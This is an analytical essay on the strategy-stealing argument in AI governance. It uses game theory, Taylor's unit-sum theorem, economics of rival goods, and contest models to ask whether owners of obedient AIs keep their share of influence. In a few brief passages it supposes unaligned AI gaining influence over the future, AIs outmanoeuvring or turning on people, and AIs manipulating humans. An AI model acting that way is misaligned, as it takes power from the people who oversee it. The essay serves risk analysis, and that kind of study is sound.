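# Rival assets and copyable knowledge in the strategy-stealing argument about AI

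## The strategy-stealing argument and the difference between rival and non-rival goods

The strategy-stealing argument concerns who will have influence over the future once AI systems do most of the work of companies, armies and governments. It holds that an owner with an obedient AI can keep its initial share of influence, because its AI could carry out a plan just as good as any a competitor's AI might find. An owner is a person, company or state for whom an AI acts, and an obedient AI, which researchers call intent-aligned, tries to do what its owner wants.

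The argument is most plausible for knowledge. If one company's AI discovers a cheaper way to train models, a second company that learns the method can use it too, and the first company still has it. But if the first company's AI buys the last large plot beside an electricity substation, the second company can't get that land by copying the idea of buying there. If every AI obeys its owner, does each owner keep its share of influence, and does the answer depend on what the owners are competing for?

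### Why the question matters: gradual disempowerment

Much of the interest in this question comes from a debate that Jan Kulveit and colleagues opened in January 2025 with a paper on what they called gradual disempowerment. They argued that people could lose control slowly, without any AI seeking power in a coordinated way, whereas most stories of AI catastrophe involve a sudden loss in which AIs outmanoeuvre people or turn on them together. On their account, economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to run them, and that need fades as machines become the more competitive choice for labour, decisions, art and even companionship.

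*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that human wages would disappear but denies that everyone would lose power. Some people own capital, and obedient AIs can invest it for them. If AIs earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to its human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition might push those wages down to subsistence, since companies can quickly build more computers to run more AIs, and governments could tax whatever remained. The danger on this view is that a few humans end up with nearly all the power. The notes include a guess that a world where all humans lose power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

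That reply relies heavily on strategy-stealing. Suppose two companies, A and B, are entering a period of very fast AI progress. The people at A tell their AI to make the company as powerful as possible. The people at B give their AI the same instruction, on the condition that they stay in charge. A pessimist expects A to win because only B has accepted a constraint. An optimist answers that B's AI can seek power exactly as A's does and defer to its humans only about how to use that power. Keeping those humans alive and informed would cost a rich company very little, so B should be at almost no disadvantage.

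*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more pessimistic about states. It argues that those that don't put accumulating power first are likely to lose influence to those that do, and that this may threaten catastrophe even if the AI is aligned. The worry is serious, but it concerns states that decline to copy their competitors and leaves open whether a state that did copy them would keep its influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges an earlier premise. It objects that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted, and it considers their forecasts rather unlikely.

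### The theorem behind the name

The phrase "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of board games, and the standard example is Hex. Two players, Red and Blue, take turns colouring empty cells on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons. Red wants an unbroken red path from top to bottom, and Blue wants a blue one from left to right. A full board always contains exactly one winning path, so the game can't end in a draw. Around 1949 the mathematician John Nash showed that whoever moves first can always win. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, sketch the proof, which goes like this with its steps spelled out:

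1. Hex is finite, hides nothing from the players and has no draws, so one of the two players must have a winning strategy.
2. Suppose that the second player has it.
3. The first player can then colour any cell at all, pretend to be the second player, and follow that winning strategy from there on. If the strategy ever calls for a cell the first player already holds, the first player colours some other cell.
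4. An extra cell of one's own colour never does harm in Hex, so the first player wins.
5. Both players can't win. The supposition in step 2 is therefore false, and the winning strategy belongs to the first player.

The proof works because the board is the same for both players and an extra move never hurts. Chess doesn't meet the second condition, because in some positions a player would be better off passing. Bodwin and Grossman point out that the same reasoning applies to a class of games in which two players take turns claiming items from a finite set and each tries to complete a winning combination. If the two players' winning combinations are the same up to relabelling, the second player can't force a win. Noughts and crosses is one of these games, and it ends in a draw with good play.

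The original strategy-stealing theorem shows that the first player in Hex can force a win. Someone who meets the phrase in a discussion of AI could easily expect it to show instead that a latecomer can catch up by imitation. In Hex, the player who "steals" the strategy is the one already a move ahead, and the cells are exclusive, because once Red has coloured one, Blue can never use it. To offset the first player's advantage, Hex players usually add a swap rule, which lets the second player take over the first player's side after seeing the opening move.

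The proof also doesn't identify a winning move. Bodwin and Grossman showed that finding one is PSPACE-hard for games of this class, and most computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve such problems in general. The problem is still PSPACE-hard when draws are impossible and both players have the same winning combinations. This is a worst-case result, and in some games of the class a good first move is obvious. Still, an owner could know that a strategy as good as a competitor's exists and be far from knowing what it is. In practice, the owner would have to learn it by watching the competitor or have an AI clever enough to work it out.

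### Christiano's assumption

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, applied the idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines a world in which unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that people don't share, controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that humans would also end up with 99% of the influence over the long-run future. The humans could be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, which would give humans 99% in total.

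The argument depends on the condition after the "if", which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible when its holders can decide later what to do with it. Money is flexible in this sense, but a law that permanently fixes one policy is not. Christiano finds the assumption quite natural for gathering resources, because an aligned AI can do what the unaligned one does but put the money in a different bank account.

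The assumption is a claim about which strategies exist, not advice to owners to copy a competitor move for move, which would often be foolish. Christiano says the assumption "isn't really true" but defends it as a good approximation. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai, a frequent critic, suggested that it is really a goal that researchers should try to achieve, on the view that doing so is feasible and would secure most of what people want. Christiano had meant it as a premise for arguments of the form "under this assumption, such-and-such an AI would lead to an acceptable outcome", but was happy for someone to find a better name for the goal.

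The post lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Several arise because some goals are hard to check. It may be easier to build an AI that pursues a simple measurable target than one that pursues what people care about, and the same goes for institutions and alliances. Others arise because people need to stay alive and to talk to one another without being manipulated, while an AI may not have these needs. A group willing to threaten mass destruction can also bargain for more than its size would otherwise allow.

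People also spend on things other than the future. If the unaligned AI puts its entire 1% into long-run influence while humans put in only a tenth of their 99%, the AI makes about 9% of the total investment. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss that doesn't change the basic dynamics, and suggests that a majority could recover some of it, for instance by taxing savers. Wei Dai replied that humanity could still lose much of what the universe has to offer through a one-time loss.

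The eleven listed failures come from what the competitors want, how well their AIs serve them and how easily others can hurt them. None covers early capture of rival assets, in which a competitor with ordinary goals and no better AI reaches a scarce asset first and keeps it.

Wei Dai also objected that an AI that respects its user's short-term wishes will respect the user's mistakes, including misunderstanding a subtle strategy and so failing to steal it. Christiano answered that he had in mind a much broader wish than "start a car company", closer to "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control". An owner who gives that instruction leaves the choice of strategy to the AI, which seems to meet the objection as long as the AI is as able as its competitors. The objection still applies to owners who won't give that instruction. Christiano conceded a related point, that some people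 may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

### Taylor's theorem

The symmetry step in the 99-to-1 example has a proof behind it. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, had earlier studied what Taylor called unit-sum games. In such a game there are *n* players, and each picks an action from the same list. Some fact about the world that the players don't know may also affect the result. Each player then receives a share. No share is negative, and the shares add up to one:

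s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1

The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions also swaps their shares and leaves everyone else's share unchanged.

Taylor's second theorem concerns a coalition that contains a large majority of the players and knows the policy of everyone outside it. A policy is a rule, possibly randomized, for choosing actions. Let *k* be a whole number greater than 1. If the coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k of the total, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. For example, with *k* = 100, a coalition of 99% of the players can secure an expected share of at least 99%.

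1. Let *m* be the number of outsiders. They make up at most 1/k of the players, so the coalition has at least (k − 1) × m members.
2. The coalition forms k − 1 teams of *m* players each. Any members left over may do as they like.
3. Each team chooses its actions by the outsiders' own policy, independently of the other teams.
4. There are now *k* groups of equal size that all behave by the same rule, namely the k − 1 teams and the outsiders. By symmetry they all have the same expected share.
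5. The shares of everyone together add up to one and none is negative, so *k* equal shares can't exceed one in total. Each is therefore at most 1/k.
6. The outsiders receive at most 1/k, and the coalition receives everything else.

The argument doesn't require the coalition to understand the world. If the outsiders know something useful, the coalition benefits from that knowledge by copying their policy. But the coalition does have to find out what the policy is, and Taylor noted that a small group may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse.

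The guaranteed share also changes in steps. A coalition with 60% of the players meets the condition only for *k* = 2, so it is guaranteed only half. A five-player game shows that a coalition of this size can actually be held to half. Each player starts with one coin and picks red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays a coin, and the smaller group divides the payments equally. If all five pick the same colour, no coins change hands. Suppose two allies always choose different colours. If the other three all choose the same colour, one of the allies is alone in the smaller group and ends up with all five coins. The best the three can do is to split two and one. Three losers then pay two winners a coin and a half each, and each side has one of the winners. The pair and the trio each finish with 2.5 coins, so three fifths of the players keep only half the money.

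Minorities fare worse in Taylor's first theorem, which describes a symmetric game with a long list of actions, where the players who choose the majority's action divide the whole pot. A majority coalition can privately agree on an action picked at random. Outsiders have to guess it and almost always guess wrong, so their expected share approaches zero as the list gets longer. An outsider who learned the chosen action would receive the same share as any member, so the majority's advantage depends entirely on keeping the action secret.

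This affects whether each owner keeps its share, because nearly every owner is in a minority. Taylor's second theorem protects a large block of owners against a small one. It does not guarantee that a company with 2% of the world's capital will still have 2% after the owners of the other 98% have combined against it. The symmetry does imply that a small owner can expect the same share as another owner of equal size if both independently follow the same policy.

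Taylor added an important caveat. In the game, everyone chooses from the same list of actions, and each action works equally well for whoever picks it. In the real world, the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances, such as its location. Building on riverside land, for example, is a good plan only for an agent that owns some. Taylor suggested treating each action as a method for turning one's circumstances into a plan, so that an agent without riverside land could apply the same method to what it does have. But it isn't obvious how to infer such a method from a competitor's behavior, and Taylor left that problem open.

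Go players have met a small version of this problem. In "mirror Go", the second player copies every move by reflecting it through the centre of the board. One way for the first player to defeat this is to fight for control of the central point, which is its own reflection, so the imitator has no matching point to take.

### Rival and non-rival goods

In economists' terms, a central point is a rival good and a method is a non-rival one. A good is rival if one owner's use of it prevents or reduces another's. Apples and hammers are rival, and so are some intangible goods, such as radio frequencies and domain names. A good is non-rival if any number of people can use it at once without using it up, as with a design, a program or a mathematical proof. Some goods fall in between, such as a road, which is non-rival when empty and becomes rival as it fills with traffic.

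Excludability is separate from rivalry. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it through secrecy, law or physical control, and a non-rival good can be excludable. For example, a company can keep an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that define the model, on guarded servers, even though a thousand other companies could run the same model at the same time if they had copies. In practice, a well-kept secret is easy to mistake for a rival good such as land, because a competitor cannot use either. But the secret may leak, or someone else may discover the same thing independently, and then both owners have all of it.

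Some rival assets, such as factories, are reproducible, meaning that people can build more of them. Others, such as locations, are in fixed supply.

| Good | Can several owners use it at once? | Can owners get more of it? | What keeps others out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published algorithm | Yes | By copying | Little, short of a patent |
| A model's secret weights | Yes | By copying, for anyone with access | Secrecy and security |
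| A factory | No | By building another, given time | Ownership and physical control |
| A particular site | No | No | Ownership and physical control |

The economist Paul Romer, who in 1986 and 1990 helped to rebuild the theory of economic growth around knowledge, showed why the difference between rival and non-rival goods has large effects. Consider a factory that makes a thousand engines a year from a certain design. To make two thousand, its owner needs a second factory with a second set of machines and workers. The owner doesn't need a second design. In symbols, let A stand for designs and X for all the rival inputs together, and let F(A, X) be the output they yield. Doubling the rival inputs alone is enough to double the output:

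F(A, 2X) = 2 × F(A, X)

If rival inputs such as factories double and the designs improve at the same time, output more than doubles. Production that uses both rival and non-rival inputs therefore has increasing returns to scale. Finding a design costs the same whether one factory uses it or fifty do. An owner with fifty factories can spread that cost over fifty times the output, and so can afford research that would bankrupt an owner with one. If the design leaks, the small owner catches up at once, but while it stays secret, non-rival knowledge favours whoever already holds more of the rival inputs.

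Romer's replication argument also assumes that a second set of rival inputs is available. That is reasonable for machines, given time. But if the first factory occupies the only site with cheap power and a deep harbour, the second will produce less, and total output will less than double.

### Where copying stops preserving shares

Taylor's theorem shows that strategy-stealing can work for rival goods as well as non-rival ones. The shares in a unit-sum game are rival because they add up to one, so whatever one player gains, the others must do without. The money in Christiano's bank-account example is also rival, since two owners can't spend the same coin. Taylor's proof still holds because copying a strategy in such a game gives the copier an equal chance at things of the kind the competitor has, rather than those very things. The proof does require that the copier face the same choice as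 the competitor, with the same results attached, and real competition can violate that in at least three ways.

The Hex theorem shows why timing matters. In Taylor's game, players choose from the same list on equal terms, and nobody starts with part of the total already taken. In Hex, players take turns, and being one cell ahead is enough to decide the game. Many real assets go to whoever claims or occupies them first, which is known as a priority rule. Under such a rule, a latecomer may follow the first mover's plan exactly and gain nothing. People disagree about how long this disadvantage lasts. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report from the American research organisation on early leads in general-purpose AI, contrasts two views. In one, rivals invest, imitate and move resources around until the lead wears away. In the other, the leader entrenches itself permanently.

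Even when all owners start at the same time, their positions are not symmetric, because they have different locations and neighbours. A method that earns one owner a fortune may earn another very little in different surroundings. Taylor's caveat covers this case.

Returns to size work differently, because they put only small owners at risk. A coalition with 99% of the players can always divide itself into teams of the outsiders' size, as in the proof, so it need not worry that small competitors will outgrow it. But if a holding twice as large gains more than twice as much, a small owner who copies a bigger competitor will see its own share shrink. Rivalry alone does not shrink a copier's share. If all owners can compete for an asset at the same time, from equally good positions, and win it in proportion to what they put in, copying preserves their shares, however scarce the asset is.

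## How much a late owner loses when the contested goods are rival

How much a late owner loses depends heavily on whether owners buy rival goods, claim them by arriving first, or fight over them. Suppose two owners with equally able AIs each want as many as possible of 100 identical sites. The figures in each case are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Sale at a market price

Suppose a government auctions all 100 sites on one day. One owner has $60 million, the other has $40 million, and both want only sites. The price settles at $1 million a site, so the first owner buys 60 and the second buys 40. Each owner's share of the sites equals its share of the wealth, so the strategy-stealing argument holds even though every site is rival.

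Arriving late does little harm if sites are priced correctly. If a site costs $1 million this year and $1.1 million next year, and other investments also grow by 10%, an owner who invests $1 million elsewhere for a year can still buy one site. The owner loses by waiting only if site prices rise faster than other investments. An owner whose AI predicted this would have bought early, but foresight is a kind of knowledge, and equally able AIs should have about the same amount of it.

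A newcomer can still lose a sale to a bidder who pays to keep others out. Suppose the last free site would earn a newcomer $10 million, while a company that owns all the other sites would lose $15 million in profits if the newcomer opened there. The company will outbid the newcomer, even if it intends to leave the site empty and the newcomer's plan for the site is as good as anyone's.

### First come, first served

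Under a priority rule, whoever claims a site first keeps it and pays nothing. Suppose each owner can claim 10 sites in its first period of activity, and this capacity doubles every period. The first mover starts two periods before the late owner.

| Period | First mover claims | Late owner claims | Sites left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
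| Total | 86 | 14 | |

In period 4 the owners could claim 80 and 20 sites, but only 20 remain, so they divide those in the same four-to-one ratio. The final split is 86 to 14, although both owners followed the same plan with the same skill.

If the first mover's current capacity consisted mostly of software and methods, the late owner could do better by copying it instead of starting from the beginning. Both owners would then claim sites at the same speed from period 3 onwards and divide the remaining 70 equally, for a final split of 65 to 35. Without copying, the late owner gets 36 fewer sites than in an even split. Copying recovers 21 of those, but it cannot recover the other 15, which are the late owner's half of the 30 sites claimed before it arrived.

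The loss grows quickly with the delay. An owner who starts with the same initial capacity but one period late gets 30 sites, two periods late 14, three periods late about 3, and four periods late none. Most of the loss comes from the doubling of capacity. If capacity stayed at 10 sites a period, an owner two periods late would still get 40 sites. The same delay can therefore lose an owner far more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow-growing one.

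A large stock of unclaimed sites also protects a late owner well, but only if it can catch up with the leader's speed. With 1,000 sites instead of 100, a late owner that copies the leader's capacity on arrival gets 48.5% of them, because the 30 lost sites are a small part of the stock. One that doesn't copy it gets 19.4%, because it claims sites a quarter as fast as the leader throughout.

### Contests

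In a contest, each side's share depends on the effort or resources it spends relative to the others. Economists often describe this with a formula that Gordon Tullock introduced in work on lobbying and similar competitions. If one side spends *x* and the other spends *y*, the first side's share is

xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, list uses of such formulas in the study of advertising, patent races, lawsuits, elections and war. The result can stand for either a share of the prize or the probability of winning all of it, as Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. The exponent *m* measures how strongly the outcome responds to a difference in spending. When *m* is close to zero, the contest is nearly a lottery, and when *m* is very large, the side that spends a little more takes everything.

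Suppose one owner has 60% of the resources, the other has 40%, and both spend all they have. The larger owner spends 1.5 times as much as the smaller. With *m* = 2, its share is 1.5² = 2.25 times the smaller owner's, or 69% of the total.

| Exponent *m* | Larger owner's share | Smaller owner's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 4 | 84% | 16% |
| 5.4 | 90% | 10% |

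The larger owner passes 90% when its share is more than nine times the smaller one's, which requires *m* to be above about 5.4, where 1.5ᵐ reaches 9. Shares stay where they started only when *m* = 1. When *m* is higher, a small owner who copies a large one's methods on a smaller scale loses share, although two owners of equal size still tie.

Small owners can limit this loss by pooling their resources. Suppose *m* = 2 and the 40% belongs to two owners with 20% each. If they compete separately against the owner with 60%, they get about 9% each, or 18% together, compared with 31% if they pool their resources.

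The exponent matters more when owners compete repeatedly. *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* (2025) studies games in which each round is a Tullock contest that moves a counter one step towards one player's end of a board. These games are closely related to an older model of two firms racing for a patent. The effect appears even in a simpler version, where both owners stake everything they hold in each round and their winnings become their stakes in the next. With *m* = 2, an owner who starts with 60% has 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. With *m* = 1, that owner still has 60% after any number of rounds.

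Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio between the two sides' spending, and Hirshleifer thought this often unrealistic. It implies that a side that spends nothing loses everything to an opponent who spends a dollar. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative based on the difference between the two amounts:

1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here *k* plays a similar role to *m*. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, *k* is 0.04, and one side values the prize at 400 while the other values it at 100. The first side spends about 66. The second does best to spend nothing, and still keeps about 7% of the prize. Hirshleifer expected this version to suit conflicts in which the losers have refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted.

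The difference formula is worrying for small owners because they can lose ground even when everyone's wealth grows at the same rate. With *k* = 0.04, spending of 60 against 40 gives the larger owner 69%. If both owners become ten times richer and spend 600 against 400, the larger one gets more than 99.9%. Their shares of wealth haven't changed, but the gap in their spending has grown from 20 to 200. Under Tullock's formula, equal growth doesn't change the split.

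An owner who already holds the asset may also have an advantage. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a version of the formula that multiplies each side's effort by a separate factor. If *m* = 1 and the holder's effort counts double, a late owner who matches it dollar for dollar gets a third, and has to spend twice as much as the holder to get half. Jia and Skaperdas (2011) note in *Technologies of Conflict* that the defender in a war usually, but not always, has the advantage.

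The main weakness of these models is that *m* is hard to measure. Jia and Skaperdas found very little empirical work on contest formulas even for war, where researchers have records of major battles from 1600 to 1989. Battles are also a poor guide to struggles over building permits or chip supplies. Without a good estimate of *m*, it's hard to know whether an owner with 40% of the resources should expect to keep 40% or 16%.

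### When influence needs both knowledge and assets

Owners rarely compete for sites alone. Some of their influence comes from knowledge, which a late owner may be able to copy in full. Suppose both owners have the same knowledge and have split the sites 86 to 14. Let *r* be the fraction of influence that depends on rival assets. The obvious calculation is a weighted average:

late owner's share = (1 − r) × 50% + r × 14%

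The late owner's share falls from 50% when *r* is zero to 32% when *r* is a half and 14% when *r* is one. If the late owner had copied the leader's capacity and so held 35 sites, its share would be 42.5% when *r* is a half.

This calculation assumes that knowledge is worth just as much to an owner with no sites. That may be nearly true of a persuasive argument, which costs almost nothing to publish, but an AI model's weights are useless without chips and electricity to run them. If an owner's influence instead equals the quality of its knowledge times the number of its sites, better knowledge increases both owners' influence by the same factor. The late owner's share then stays at 14%, against 86% for the other owner, even if nearly all progress comes from ideas that the late owner can freely copy.

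In intermediate cases, having more of one good partly makes up for having less of the other. A common model multiplies knowledge raised to the power 1 − *r* by sites raised to the power *r*. The table gives the late owner's share under each assumption.

| Fraction *r* | Knowledge works without sites | Each good partly replaces the other | Influence is knowledge times sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 41% | 39% | 14% |
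| 0.5 | 32% | 29% | 14% |
| 0.75 | 23% | 20% | 14% |

The first two assumptions give similar results here only because the late owner has some sites. If it had none, simple addition would still give it 37.5% when *r* is a quarter, while the other two assumptions would give it nothing.

An asset's share of costs is a reasonable guide to *r* only if the late owner can buy the asset at the market price, since the owner's disadvantage is then no worse than a higher bill. If nobody will sell to the late owner, *r* should instead reflect how much influence it would have left without the asset. Suppose electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of running a data centre. Setting *r* to 0.1 in the weighted average would leave the late owner with 46%, but if nobody will sell it electricity, its data centre will produce nothing.

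### Two games in which the total isn't fixed

Taylor's theorem in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* requires a fixed total. Wei Dai objects that the real world clearly doesn't meet this condition, especially in technological races, and gives two small games to show why it matters.

The button game has two players, A and B. At most one can win, and both may lose. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and a double loss at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and may press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same three options, with a 60% chance of winning if it presses. If B passes too, each player has a 50% chance of winning.

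The way to solve the game is to start from the end:

1. If B gets the button, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing. B will press.
2. A can foresee this. For A, passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because there is a 60% chance that B wins.
3. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A, and surrendering is worth 2.
4. A surrenders, and B wins without running any risk.

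A gives up because it cares about avoiding a double loss and B doesn't. Timing and ability don't explain the result, since A has the same button as B and gets to use it first. If B had A's preferences, passing would be worth 2.5 to B, both players would pass, and each would win half the time.

The game violates the unit-sum assumption, because the two players' values add up to 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins and 0 if both lose. It's less clear that the game violates Christiano's assumption, which concerns influence. A has an aggressive strategy, pressing, that would give it a 60% chance of winning. A declines because the risk is too high by its own standards, but an owner that wanted only influence would press.

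Wei Dai's other game concerns two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. They compete by burning part of what they have, for instance as fuel for colony ships. If A burns *a* and B burns *b*, they divide the second galaxy by Tullock's formula with *m* = 1. A ends up with

0.5 − a + a / (a + b)

When A burns slightly more, it wins b / (a + b)² units of the second galaxy for each extra unit burned. A therefore burns more until b / (a + b)² = 1, where the gain equals the extra amount burned. B faces the same choice, so a and b are equal, which gives 1 / (4a) = 1 and a = 0.25. Each player burns half its holding, wins half the second galaxy and finishes with 0.75. If they had agreed to divide the second galaxy equally without a race, each would have finished with 1.

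The players' positions are symmetric, and each keeps half of what is left. The game violates only the assumption of a fixed total, because a quarter of everything they could have owned has been destroyed. That loss doesn't matter to an owner who cares only about its share, but it matters a lot to one who wanted to use the resources.

The shares can also change when the players start with unequal holdings. Suppose the larger player starts with three quarters of the first galaxy and the smaller one with a quarter. The best choice for each is still to burn 0.25 of a galaxy, which is everything the smaller player has. They split the second galaxy evenly and finish with 1 and 0.5 galaxies, so the smaller player's share rises from a quarter to a third. The larger player could prevent this by copying its opponent and burning everything it has. It would then win three quarters of the second galaxy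 and keep its 75% share, but it would finish with 0.75 galaxies instead of 1. Strategy-stealing would therefore be a mistake for the larger player unless it cared more about its share than about its total.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Wei Dai that the world would be mostly unit-sum once alignment was almost fully solved, at least for people who care mainly about long-run resources. Greenblatt allowed for a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that could destroy everything. Greenblatt also guessed that a real race into space would burn only a small fraction of the available resources, and that a truce would be fairly easy to negotiate because few parties would want expansion for its own sake.

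Wei Dai answered that easy negotiation wouldn't rescue the strategy-stealing argument. In the button game nobody presses, and no other outcome would be better for both players, yet the cautious player gets the worse deal. Some parties can credibly threaten to risk everything and others can't, and the cautious ones can't copy that advantage. This seems right to me as a point about theory—

a truce can be easy to reach and still favour whoever made the threat.

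Another participant in the discussion attributed only two of Christiano's eleven failures to a total that isn't fixed. This person said that people who invoke strategy-stealing mostly use it to look for specific reasons it might fail, and then try to judge how serious those reasons are. A different participant complained that people often cite the assumption as though it were proven.

The amount wasted in the galaxy game depends on the contest formula. With an exponent *m* of up to 2, each player burns *m*/2 of its holding. If *m* is 0.2, extra effort brings little advantage and each burns only a tenth of its holding, which is close to Greenblatt's picture. If *m* is 2, each burns everything it has. Hirshleifer also showed that under Tullock's formula two sides can never settle on spending nothing, since the slightest effort by one would win the whole prize. They can settle on it under the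 difference formula. For example, with a prize of 100 and *k* = 0.04, neither side gains by starting a fight, and each keeps 50.

### Buying the asset, replacing it or changing the rule

A late owner shut out by a priority rule could buy sites from the first mover. Suppose each owner also has 100 units of money and each site is worth one unit. After the race that ended 86 to 14, the first mover's total wealth is 186 and the late owner's is 114. If the late owner buys 36 sites at the market price, both have 50 sites, but their wealth is unchanged. The late owner can use its knowledge on as many sites as the first mover can, but it hasn't recovered the value of the sites that the first mover got for nothing.

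If the late owner rents the sites instead, it pays the first mover a scarcity rent, income that an owner earns because nobody can increase the supply of an asset. This matters less when the sites are worth little compared with everything else. If each owner had 1,000 units of money instead of 100, the late owner would still have 48% of total wealth after losing the race so badly. Buying therefore works well when the loss is modest and the holder is willing to sell. A company protecting its profits may refuse, and so may a government that considers the asset vital to its security.

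Substitutes limit what a holder can charge. If a good site yields 10 units a year and a free one elsewhere yields 8, no sensible tenant will pay more than 2 for the good site. But substitutes don't remove the advantage of speed. Suppose there are another 100 sites, each worth four fifths as much as an original, and the owners claim these after the first 100 run out. A late owner's final share of the total value rises from 14% to 17% if it never catches up in capacity, and from 35% to 42% if it copies the leader's capacity on arrival.

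New knowledge can also create substitutes, such as a design that needs less land or power. The late owner's AI might invent one. Even if the first mover then copied it, the invention would help the late owner by making the first mover's stock of sites less valuable.

The late owners' remaining option is to change the priority rule. Christiano has pointed out that a majority can stop a minority without copying it. For example, a first mover might hold 40% of all wealth and three late owners 20% each. If the three control the legislature, they can replace the rule with an auction, limit how many sites anyone may hold, or tax scarcity rents, even if they are all slower than the first mover.

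This can work very well if the majority acts early. In the race for 100 sites, though, 80 are gone by the end of period 3, so a legislature that takes that long to agree on an auction has only 20 left to sell. It could still tax or confiscate the other 80, but that is likely to meet much more resistance. The majority also needs an authority that can bind the first mover, and none may exist if the owners are rival states.

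Three owners who can take sites from a fourth can also take sites from a small owner who has done nothing to provoke them. If the first mover is willing to risk destroying everything, as B is in the button game, a cautious majority may let it keep the sites.

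## Model weights, algorithms and training methods

In the race for 100 sites, a late owner that copied the leader's capacity on arrival finished with 35 sites, and one that never copied it finished with 14. Real owners are likely to fall between the two, because copying takes time and some knowledge is hard to obtain. An AI developer's knowledge takes four main forms: published ideas, secret methods, model weights, and training data. All four are non-rival, but they differ in how expensive they are to copy and how well the owner can keep others from getting a copy.

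### Published ideas and secret methods

To use a published idea, a competitor needs little more than the time to understand and test it. In 2026 Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, published experiments on a new way of connecting a model's layers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that a model built this way performed as well as a standard one with 20% less training compute, the amount of calculation chips do while a model learns. Any company that reads about the technique can try to achieve the same saving.

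Developers leave much of what they know out of their papers, such as the exact mixture of data, the order of the training stages and the experiments that failed. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, and gave competition and safety as the reasons. But a competitor that knows a result is possible may work out independently how to achieve it. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without explaining how to train one. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method.

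Staff also take methods with them when they change jobs. An employee can't work full time for two companies, but both can use what the employee knows.

Governments sometimes try to stop knowledge from leaving this way. Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, describes Manus, a start-up that built a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said the deal was off.

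### Model weights

Weights are very expensive to produce and almost free to copy. A model with two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) takes up about two terabytes at one byte per parameter. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in under half an hour. Someone copying the weights doesn't need to understand how the developer trained the model.

Developers of the leading closed models keep the weights on guarded servers and sell access through an API, which passes customers' requests to the model and returns its answers. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. *Open Language Models* (2026), by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, though people often apply it to any model with published weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined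 sixteen notable open releases and found none with the full data recipe. Someone who downloads the weights therefore has a working model and can train it further at modest cost, but may not know how to make its successor.

Running the copy requires chips, which are rival goods. Holding two terabytes in memory takes at least eleven chips with 192 gigabytes each. *Our latest work*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each. One working copy needs several hundred thousand dollars' worth of chips, and a service with millions of customers needs far more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A late owner can rent chips if someone has spare ones.

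An owner can also rent a model. Anyone who pays for API access to a newly released closed model gets it on the same day as every other customer. For most owners, renting is a better response to a competitor's lead than copying. But they then depend on the developer, which can raise its price, refuse to serve them or keep its best model for its own use.

### Training data

*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) builds an economic model around the non-rivalry of data. Its standard example is data that a company uses in machine learning to improve a product. Suppose ten carmakers each have a million hours of driving recordings. If they share them, each can train on ten million hours, and none loses any of its own. Data brings increasing returns for the same reason that designs do in Romer's factory example.

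Companies may still refuse to share their data. In Jones and Tonetti's model, they fear creative destruction, in which a competitor uses their data to build something better and takes their customers. One remedy in the model is to give consumers property rights in their own data. Consumers would weigh their privacy against the money they could make by selling the same records to many buyers, and the outcome would be close to the best possible. Consumer ownership would also help a late owner, who could buy the records that the first mover already has.

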